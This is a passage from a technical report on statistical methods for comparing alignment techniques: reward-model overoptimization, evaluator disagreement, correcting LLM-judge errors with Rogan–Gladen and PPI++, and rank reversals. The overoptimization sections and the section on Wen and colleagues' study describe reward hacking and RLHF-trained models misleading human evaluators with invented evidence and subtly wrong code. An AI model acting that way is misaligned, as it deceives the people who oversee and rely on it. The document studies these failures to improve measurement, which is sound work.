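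Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) dealt with the arbitrary scales by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero, then rescaling them to fit known preference probabilities. A team with enough human labels could do something similar by fitting one multiplier per reward model to a shared set of human preferences. This gives the gains a common unit, but it does not correct a scale on which the same difference in reward reflects a stronger preference in one range than in another.

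### Testing a method on the reward it was trained on

A method that optimises against a reward model finds responses that score highly, either because they are good or because their scores are too high. The gain in reward can therefore overstate the gain in quality. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. Suppose the true quality of responses has a variance of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors that also have a variance of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 responses will have a reward about 2.50 above the mean. Gao and colleagues show that in this situation the share of the gain that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. That share is one half here, so the true gain is 1.25.

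Suppose a DPO model, trained on unrelated data, has a true gain of 1.5. Its gain as measured by the same reward model would also average about 1.5, because its responses were not selected for the reward model's errors. Best-of-16 would therefore appear better by 1 point, although DPO's responses are actually better by 0.25.

A second reward model removes the distortion only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both were trained on the same preference data and share half of their error variance, the gain from best-of-16 measured by the second would be about 1.87, still 50% above the true figure. The same caution applies to DPO, which fits the preference data directly, so a reward model trained on that data will tend to share the DPO model's mistakes, much as related LLM judges do in preference leakage.

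### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of continued optimisation against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies with best-of-n and PPO. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

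They described the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls below the starting model's beyond d = a/b. Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

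Their results also show that it is hard to compare two methods fairly. PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so matching two methods on KL divergence doesn't equalise how much they have optimised. Matching them on proxy reward doesn't solve the problem either, because PPO had a lower gold reward than best-of-n at low proxy rewards but a higher peak gold reward. Which method looks better can therefore depend on how far each one was optimised.

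Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted GPT-4 win rates for DPO and similar methods, and that correcting for length did not stop win rates from declining. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin during the first pass through the training data. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

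In newer experiments, Aouad and colleagues measured how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each test prompt had 8,192 responses to choose from. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as much data raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. In their theory, the useful KL budget also grows only with log M, and a method that exceeds it risks raising proxy reward without improving quality.

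In both experiments, the gold standard is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated with each other, and that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. The decline could start earlier with human evaluators.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, checked for the same failure with an LLM judge. They steered Qwen3-8B with ARGS, which uses a reward model to help choose each token and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. As they gave the reward more weight, the average reward rose, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the steered response at least as good as the unsteered one fell below 40%. That share includes ties, so the steered model lost more than 60% of comparisons outright.

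### Scoring with a different reward model

Wang and colleagues also guided generation with one reward model and scored the results with another. Their method, SRS, passes the reward through an S-shaped curve around a threshold chosen for each prompt. The table shows the gains over plain steering from SRS and from a simpler alternative that standardises the reward.

| Guiding reward model | Scoring reward model | SRS | Standardised reward |
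|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Llama | +0.17 | −1.50 |
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen | Skywork-Qwen | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | +0.31 | +0.11 |

The last row used controlled decoding, a different steering method, and the others used ARGS.

SRS had the highest score in every row, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't specific to one reward model. The sizes of the differences are much harder to interpret. Between the first two rows, SRS's gain hardly changed, while the standardised version's loss almost disappeared. A change of unit alone would have multiplied both by the same factor. One possible explanation is that standardising weakened the steering, which greatly reduced the reward under the guiding model but caused little loss of quality that another model could detect.

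Wang and colleagues explain the difference between the gains of 0.31 and 0.06 by saying that UltraRM's preferences are closer to Skywork-Llama's than to Skywork-Qwen's. The two gains are in different units and come from different steering methods, so comparing their sizes can't support this explanation. The researchers' direct measures of disagreement are more informative because they don't depend on units. For each of 300 prompts, each reward model ranked ten responses from the same language model, which gives 45 pairs per prompt.

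| Reward models compared | Pairs ordered differently (of 45) | Disagreement rate | Same top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 18.13 | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 13.95 | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Random orderings | 22.5 | 50% | 10% |

The first column is the Kendall distance, or disagreement rate. Kendall's τ is one minus twice that rate, which gives 0.19 and 0.38 for these pairs. Responses from one language model tend to be similar and therefore hard to rank, but the same is true of responses from two methods that share an SFT model.

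In a different task, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of items with rankings based on people's votes on a website. The average rank correlation (τ) was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. Part of the difference is explained by the voters seeing images and being able to apply personal taste, but the results still show that reward models can agree with each other more than with people.

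Reward models can score the same response differently even when they share a base model and training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten such models, trained in parallel from a partly trained base. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmark subsets, which is a standard deviation of about 2. Some of that variance may arise because some models give higher scores to all responses than others do. Those differences cancel when two responses are compared, so the variance may overstate how much the models disagree about which response is better.

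### Agreement within two panels

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas et al., 2025) evaluates five techniques with both a panel of three LLM judges and a panel of three reward models. Three of the techniques are "aligners", models trained to rewrite another model's response. The other two are finished instruction-tuned models from Llama and Mistral, so this is not a controlled comparison of training methods. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which most of the panel preferred the corrected response to the original. Fleiss' κ measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks.

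| Technique | Win rate, LLM judges | Win rate, reward models | κ, LLM judges | κ, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 99.4 | 96.5 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Llama instruct | 97.2 | 87.4 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Mistral instruct | 92.2 | 87.5 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| w2s-aligner | 92.0 | 86.5 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| ethical-aligner | 49.0 | 36.3 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

LLM judges put Llama 5 points ahead of Mistral, while reward models scored them equally. But the LLM judges assessed which response was free of harmful content, and the reward models scored responses in general, so we can't attribute the difference to the type of evaluator alone.

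The low values of κ are hard to interpret when one answer dominates, because judges can agree on almost every pair and still have a low κ. If each judge prefers the corrected response 97% of the time, two judges will agree on 94.2% of pairs by chance, and a κ of 0.17 corresponds to agreement on 95.2%. Azmat and colleagues conclude from the pattern in their table that judges agree more when the responses contain harm, but the lopsided win rates could produce much of the same pattern.

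Pooling all the experiments reverses the result. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, is 0.43 for the reward models and 0.28 for the LLM judges. Pooled agreement also includes agreement about which techniques win more often, which is closer to what a comparison of methods needs. A paper should therefore report each evaluator's win rate for each method as well as an agreement coefficient.

### What benchmark accuracy can show

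The three reward models on that panel have similar overall scores on RewardBench 2 (75.3 to 78.4), yet they often disagreed about individual responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%. The sixth tests whether the model scores all the valid answers to a question above all the invalid ones, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the valid answers.

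The domain scores matter more than the average for choosing an evaluator. The same three reward models score 94% to 97% on safety but only 38% to 50% on following precise instructions, so they would be poor evaluators of a method whose main benefit is better instruction-following.

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model chooses among responses, but a poor predictor of PPO results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. In PPO experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good results, and some of the highest-scoring ones gave much worse results because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good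 RLHF training. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model must also be reliable on the unusual responses that optimisation produces, which a fixed test set may not contain.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why a reward model's accuracy is only weakly linked to how much a language model improves when trained with it. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for accuracy measures that ignored errors unlikely to do harm.

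Their theory shows that some errors even help training. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre but common one 0.8, and all others −1. A language model trained on these true values can get stuck on the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores that response −1, training moves directly to the best one. But as an evaluator, the same reward model would wrongly rate a method that usually gives the mediocre response no better than one that gives bad responses. A reward model's success in training a language model is therefore not evidence that it can measure the gap between two methods. High benchmark accuracy is better evidence, but the benchmark's wrong answers are usually easier to spot than the differences between two similar methods.

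### Using reward models in a comparison

1. **List every reward model and preference dataset behind each method.** Include those that selected checkpoints, tuned settings or filtered data, since selection also favours a reward model's errors.
2. **Hold out at least three reward models.** They should come from different model families and have learned from preference data that neither method used. Different names are not enough: two of the three on Azmat and colleagues' panel were Skywork models.
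3. **Measure how much they disagree.** Have each one rank several responses to the same prompts, and report the share of pairs they order differently. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) picks out the responses on which two reward models' normalised scores differ most, and reading a sample of these can show what divides the panel.
4. **Convert scores to preferences within each prompt.** Use the same coding of wins, losses and ties as for the other evaluator classes, and never average raw rewards across models.
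5. **Analyse the held-out reward models as their own evaluator class.** Use the class-nested variance model for this.
6. **Report the gain under the training reward separately.** In the earlier example design for DPO and PPO, PPO's own reward model would be a fourth scorer, outside the panel of three. If PPO wins 70% of prompts under its own reward and 54% under the held-out models, the paper's result for reward models is 54%.
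7. **Repeat the scoring at several points in training.** If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out win rate falls, the method has probably passed its peak. Choose each method's stopping point under the same rules as its other settings.

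## Human raters, and correcting other evaluators against them

When LLM judges or reward models disagree, researchers usually ask people to decide. But human raters also differ in which methods they favour, so a comparison based on three annotators depends on which three were chosen, just as one based on three LLM judges does.

### Variation among human raters

On SummEval, where three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles, the human raters disagreed more than LLM judges did about which systems were better, relative to the real variance between systems. Anand's figures imply a ceiling of about 0.75 for one expert, 0.60 for one crowd worker and 0.88 to 0.93 for one LLM judge. Averaging three experts' ratings raises the expert ceiling to 0.90.

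These ceilings measure consistency rather than accuracy, and any preference the LLM judges share raises theirs. The crowd workers' ceiling is uncertain because they barely distinguished the systems (a variance of about 0.002), so a small error in that variance would change the ceiling a lot. Anand also warns that this one old task may make LLM judges look better than they are.

People can still be much more alike than LLM judges in severity. On the American school essays, Sunkavalli found that two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would be expected to span a wider range than two people, but even after adjusting for this, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much. Rater training can evidently produce a common standard of strictness, which is very important for grading pupils but matters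 very little for comparing two methods.

The standard error of a human win rate should account for variation across raters as well as across prompts. Suppose individual raters' win rates for method B have a true standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The average over three raters then has a standard error of 3.5 points, however many prompts they read, and the average over twelve has a standard error of 1.7 points.

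### When people approve wrong answers

A large enough sample of people settles, by definition, a paper's claim that people prefer B's responses. But people can be wrong about whether B's responses are more accurate, and a model trained on human approval may learn to produce the errors they miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after PPO training on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each response. In the other, it wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators did not know which model had produced a response.

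| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three settings. The starting models came from supervised fine-tuning, so an ordinary human evaluation would have reported a clear gain for PPO over SFT. The students spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that was wrong but still passed the students' own tests.

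Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The software cut each passage to 482 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only how persuasive an argument sounded. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer base model, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

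Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The critics have the stronger argument about the reading task, because a model can learn little except persuasion when the evidence is cut from its prompt. The critique weakens the programming result less. About a third of those prompts were also truncated, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

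The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is much stronger evidence about measurement, because whatever the training flaws did to the models, human raters scored them as improved and did not detect the flaws. Quick approval is too weak a reference for a claim about correctness, which needs something like an answer key, thorough tests or experts without a time limit.

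### How a judge's errors distort a rate

Suppose a team has trusted human labels for only a few hundred responses, and an LLM judge's scores for thousands. The team can use the labels to measure how often the judge is wrong, then use simple arithmetic to work out how those errors distort the judge's results.

Let θ be the share of a method's responses that people consider acceptable. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of acceptable responses that it accepts. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of unacceptable responses that it rejects. The judge also wrongly accepts 1 − q₀ of the unacceptable responses, so the rate it reports is

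p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θJ + (1 − q₀)

Here J = q₁ + q₀ − 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge. When J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. The equation also applies to win rates, with θ as the share of pairs in which people prefer B's response.

The error depends on the method's true rate as well as on the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, which overestimates any method whose true rate is below 0.75 and underestimates any method above that. Even if its error rates are the same for every method, this judge shrinks the gap between any two methods to 60% of its true size. That fraction is J, the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1.

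### Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests, solves the equation for θ:

1. The judge scores all the responses, which gives p.
2. People label a sample that the judge has also scored. The judge's acceptance rate among the responses people accept estimates q₁, and its rejection rate among those people reject estimates q₀.
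3. The corrected rate is θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval. If the judge scores n responses and the labelled sample contains m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²

Judge calls are cheap, so a team can run enough of them to make the first term negligible. The other two terms depend on the number of human labels. Dividing by J² means that halving J doubles the width of the interval. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, for instance by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict when estimating each error rate.

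They give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's length below 0.1. The example is unusual because the judge accepts 30% of responses and has a specificity of 0.70, which makes the corrected rate zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero. For a method with a true rate of 0.60 and the same judge, the variance formula gives about 560 labels for a length of 0.1, split equally between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Labelling 370 random responses and ignoring the judge would be as precise. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the correction would need only about 225 labels.

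Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels differently. Instead of estimating two error rates, it measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled responses, and adds that difference to the judge's average on the rest. PPI++ is a refinement that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

θ = (human average on the labelled set) + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled set − judge's average on the labelled set)

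With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the λ that minimizes variance as the covariance between the human and judge scores, divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the judge's scores. Here n is the number of labelled responses and N the number of unlabelled ones.

Suppose people label 100 random responses from method B and accept 61. The judge accepts 48 of those 61 and 8 of the other 39, or 56 in all. It also accepts 59% of 2,000 unlabelled responses. The covariance between the human labels and the judge's scores is 0.48 − 0.61 × 0.56, or 0.138, and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.56 × 0.44, or 0.246. λ is therefore 0.138/((1 + 100/2,000) × 0.246), or about 0.53. The PPI++ estimate is 0.61 + 0.53 × (0.59 − 0.56), or about 0.626, compared with 0.61 from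 the human labels alone.

| Estimate | Rate for method B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.590 | 0.011, ignoring bias |
| 100 human labels alone | 0.610 | 0.049 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.662 | 0.073 |
| Plain PPI | 0.640 | 0.047 |
| PPI++ | 0.626 | 0.040 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about method B. PPI++ keeps that evidence, and its estimate with 100 labels is about as precise as one based on 145 human labels alone.

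The two estimators also need different labels. PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of the responses being evaluated, so each alignment method needs its own. Rogan–Gladen can use labelled responses from elsewhere, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the share of acceptable responses differs between the labelled and evaluated sets, while PPI can be biased in that case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, building the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate that can let them vary between groups of responses.

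PPI also works for rubric scores. In Sunkavalli's essay data, calibrating judges on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. It corrected each judge's general severity but not its disagreements about particular essays. Calling a judge repeatedly made its scores more stable but not more accurate. Applying the same severity correction to two methods would not change the gap between them, so a team comparing them has to measure the correction separately for each.

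No estimator can correct errors in the human labels themselves. In Wen and colleagues' first setting, about half of the model's answers were wrong, and the human evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by 23.5 points. That alone would add about 12 points to the overall approval rate. With those evaluators' labels, PPI++ would reproduce the false gain with a narrower interval.

### Sharing one correction between two methods

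A team with human labels for an existing method may want to apply the judge's error rates on that method to a new method. This can give wrong results if the judge's error rates differ between the two, as in the example below, where people accept 60% of method A's responses and 65% of method B's.

| | Method A | Method B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 | |
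| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.80 | |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| Rate the judge reports | 0.66 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Both corrected with A's figures | 0.60 | 0.483 | −0.117 |
| Each corrected with its own figures | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

The judge's rates are 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66 for A and 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.59 for B, which puts A ahead even though B's true rate is higher. Correcting B's rate with A's error rates gives (0.59 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.483, which is even further below B's true rate of 0.65. Correcting it with B's own error rates gives (0.59 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.65.

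A shared correction cannot fix a gap with the wrong sign. If both methods have the same q₀ and q₁, the difference between their corrected rates is the judge's original gap divided by J. For any imperfect judge that is better than chance, J lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by it enlarges the gap and keeps its sign. Switching to PPI++ with borrowed labels doesn't help, because Fiedler (2026) proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when λ is set to 1/J, the value needed to remove the bias.

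Fiedler recommends reporting J for each method and the difference between them, ΔJ, as warning signs. A large ΔJ is good evidence against sharing, but a small one does not justify it. In the example ΔJ is exactly zero, because B's lower sensitivity offsets its higher specificity. Fiedler's own formula for the bias shows why this matters. When B borrows A's figures, the error in B's rate is

[θ_B(J_B − J_A) − (q₀_B − q₀_A)]/J_A

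The first term is zero here, and the second is −0.10/0.60 = −0.167, which accounts for the whole drop from 0.65 to 0.483. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

One of Fiedler's real comparisons shows the same kind of offset. Mistral Large judged answers from two finished models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to engineering questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the judge's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, with an interval that excluded zero, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. Gemma's true lead was 0.012. The judge's verdicts gave a lead of 0.093, and the shared correction raised it to 0.208.

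Such differences are likely when the evaluated models are better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme case for yes-or-no questions. If several models all correctly answer every question the judge would, plus some it would get wrong, the judge ranks them in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks each of those extra correct answers wrong.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

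Fiedler simulated comparisons with a true gap of 0.05 and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were equal. J was 0.3 for the first model and higher for the second, and the shared correction became more biased as the difference, ΔJ, grew. At a ΔJ of 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the judge's raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time throughout. These conditions favoured separate correction because the simulated data matched its assumptions.

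The MMLU-Pro data were a harder test. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for evaluation. On biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points.

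| Estimate of Gemma's lead (95% interval) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels from Qwen | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, same total number of labels as shared | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
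| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) | +0.133 (+0.082 to +0.185) |

The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was actually 5 points ahead, and the interval excluded zero by a wide margin. This happened mainly because Mistral Large had lower sensitivity on Gemma's answers, accepting 74.6% of the correct ones compared with 98.8% of Qwen's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so labelling some of Gemma's answers would have revealed the problem.

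Even PPI++ overestimated the lead nearly threefold here, although it got the sign right. Three of its four intervals excluded the true value. At such a low J, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels for Gemma, and the two judges led to almost the same overestimate. An unlucky choice of calibration questions is therefore a plausible explanation.

The warning signs were much weaker on the maths questions, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models were practically tied, with a true difference of 0.003, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other. PPI++ gave Qwen a lead of less than 0.01, with intervals that included zero. Methods that share an SFT model often differ by just as little, so the same kind of error could produce a false lead there too.

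### How many labels a judge can save

If each method needs its own labels, the judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number needed. Dorner and colleagues found that with random sampling and yes-or-no scores, no unbiased estimator can beat PPI++ with the best λ, which multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), even with unlimited judge calls. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones.

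They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. Intuitively, if a model fails on 10% of prompts and the judge is wrong on at least 10%, the judge makes at least as many errors as there are failures to find.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor slightly. The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is four.

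The theorem's condition often fails for win rates, because two similar methods each win about half the time and most judges agree with people more often than that. But the general limit still applies. When the two methods win equally often and the judge's errors favour neither, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Judge's agreement with human votes | Most that the judge can multiply the labels by |
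|---|---|
| 70% | 1.19 |
| 80% | 1.56 |
| 85% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.78 |

Human disagreement makes the higher rows hard to reach. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, if every pair of responses were equally contentious, a judge that always chose the response most contractors preferred would match a single contractor's vote only 84% of the time, which gives a factor of 1.85. A team should therefore budget for well over half the labels it would need without a judge.

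### Spending a limited labelling budget

Suppose a team has six methods and can afford 600 human labels. With 100 labels per method, PPI++ would give each rate a standard error of about 4 points, as in the example above. If the errors were independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two methods would be about 11 points, too wide to detect most published gains.

It is better to spend the labels on the comparison in the headline claim, split equally between its two methods. With 300 labels each, the margin falls to about 6.5 points. An equal split is close to optimal even when the judge is much more accurate on one method than the other. In the biology case, the optimal share for Gemma would have been 51%. For the other four methods, the paper can report the judge's raw results and describe them as that judge's preferences.

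Both methods should answer the same randomly chosen prompts, and the team should apply PPI++ to the gap between the methods on each prompt instead of to each method's rate. This removes the effect of prompt difficulty that both methods share, which usually narrows the interval further. If the team calculates the interval by resampling, it should keep the two responses to each prompt together.

For a claim about preference, people should compare the two responses directly. Labelling 300 pairs takes about as much work as labelling 600 single responses. Combined with unlimited calls to a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, those 300 labels would give a margin of error of about 4.5 points of win rate. The labels also come from the comparison under study, so the team doesn't need to use error rates measured on a different comparison.

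Most labels should come from different prompts, with the work spread over a dozen or more raters. A few prompts should each go to several raters, to show how much raters disagree. The standard intervals for both estimators omit this disagreement because they treat the human label as the truth, so the team must add it. If the claim is about correctness, it is better to buy fewer labels and give raters enough time to check each response.

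Reusing one method's error rates for another is rarely worth the risk, because checking whether the rates differ takes enough labels to correct each method separately. Detecting a difference in sensitivity between 0.90 and 0.80 with 80% power takes about 200 acceptable responses from each method. At the rates in the worked example, that means labelling more than 300 responses per method.

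## Detecting and reading rank reversals

A rank reversal occurs when two evaluators rank the same two methods in opposite orders. One possible cause is noise, since each evaluator has judged a limited set of prompts and chance can push a small positive gap below zero. The other is a crossing interaction, in which the evaluators really prefer different methods. Judging more prompts will usually remove a reversal due to noise, but it makes a crossing interaction clearer.

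### How often one evaluator reverses a gap

Suppose method B's average lead over method A, across the whole universe of evaluators, is D. An evaluator drawn at random from that universe has its own leaning for or against each method, and each leaning has variance σ²_mj. With unlimited prompts, the gap this evaluator reports is D plus the difference between its two leanings, which has variance 2σ²_mj. If the leanings are normally distributed, the chance that the reported gap has the wrong sign is

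Φ(−D/√(2σ²_mj))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

For the three strongest models in the five-by-five MT-Bench table, σ²_mj was 0.042, so √(2σ²_mj) is 0.29.

| Pair | Average gap | Predicted chance of a reversal | Judges that reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over Claude | 0.138 | 32% | 1 of 5 |
| GPT over Claude | 0.104 | 36% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini over GPT | 0.034 | 45% | 1 of 5 |

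The five judges produced five reversals in fifteen comparisons, close to the predicted rate. GPT's average lead over Claude comes mostly from the GPT judge, which favoured its own model by 0.76 points. The predictions are rough because σ²_mj is estimated from only five judges. Over its 95% interval, the first predicted chance ranges from about 24% to 40%.

If one judge has probability p of reversing a gap, two judges drawn independently will contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p). At a gap of 0.138 that is 43%, so two papers that each used one judge could easily rank these models in opposite orders, even if neither contains a mistake. Averaging over n judges divides σ²_mj by n. Using six judges would lower the chance of a reversal from 32% to 12% at a gap of 0.138, but only from 45% to 39% at 0.034.

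With n_p prompts and one verdict per response, σ²_mj in the formula becomes σ²_mj + (σ²_mp + σ²_mpj + σ²_e)/n_p. The median published gain on MT-Bench is 0.17 points. For a true gain of that size, the variance components from Anand's nine-judge study of the benchmark give a 30% chance of reversal with 30 prompts, 27% with 80 and 24% with unlimited prompts. Most of the risk therefore comes from the choice of judge. Judges may disagree less about two methods applied to the same SFT model than about the systems in Anand's study, which would lower all three percentages.

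### Testing for a real crossing

Showing a rank reversal requires evidence that the gap between the methods is positive under one evaluator and negative under the other. A significant difference between the two gaps is not enough, because both evaluators may favor the same method, one by a large margin and the other by a small one.

For two evaluators chosen in advance, the test takes three steps:

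1. Calculate each evaluator's gap on every prompt, then the average gap and its standard error over prompts.
2. Divide each average gap by its standard error.
3. Conclude that the preferences cross if one ratio is above 1.645 and the other is below −1.645. This gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

In the summarisation experiment in the original DPO paper, DPO's win rate over PPO was 8 points above an even split with human raters and 3 points below it with GPT-4's simple prompt. The standard errors are about 3 points, so the human result is 2.7 standard errors above an even split but the GPT-4 result is only 1.0 below it, and the data do not establish a reversal. The 11-point difference between the two win rates is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is good evidence that GPT-4 favoured DPO less than people did. The apparent reversal disappeared under GPT-4's second prompt.

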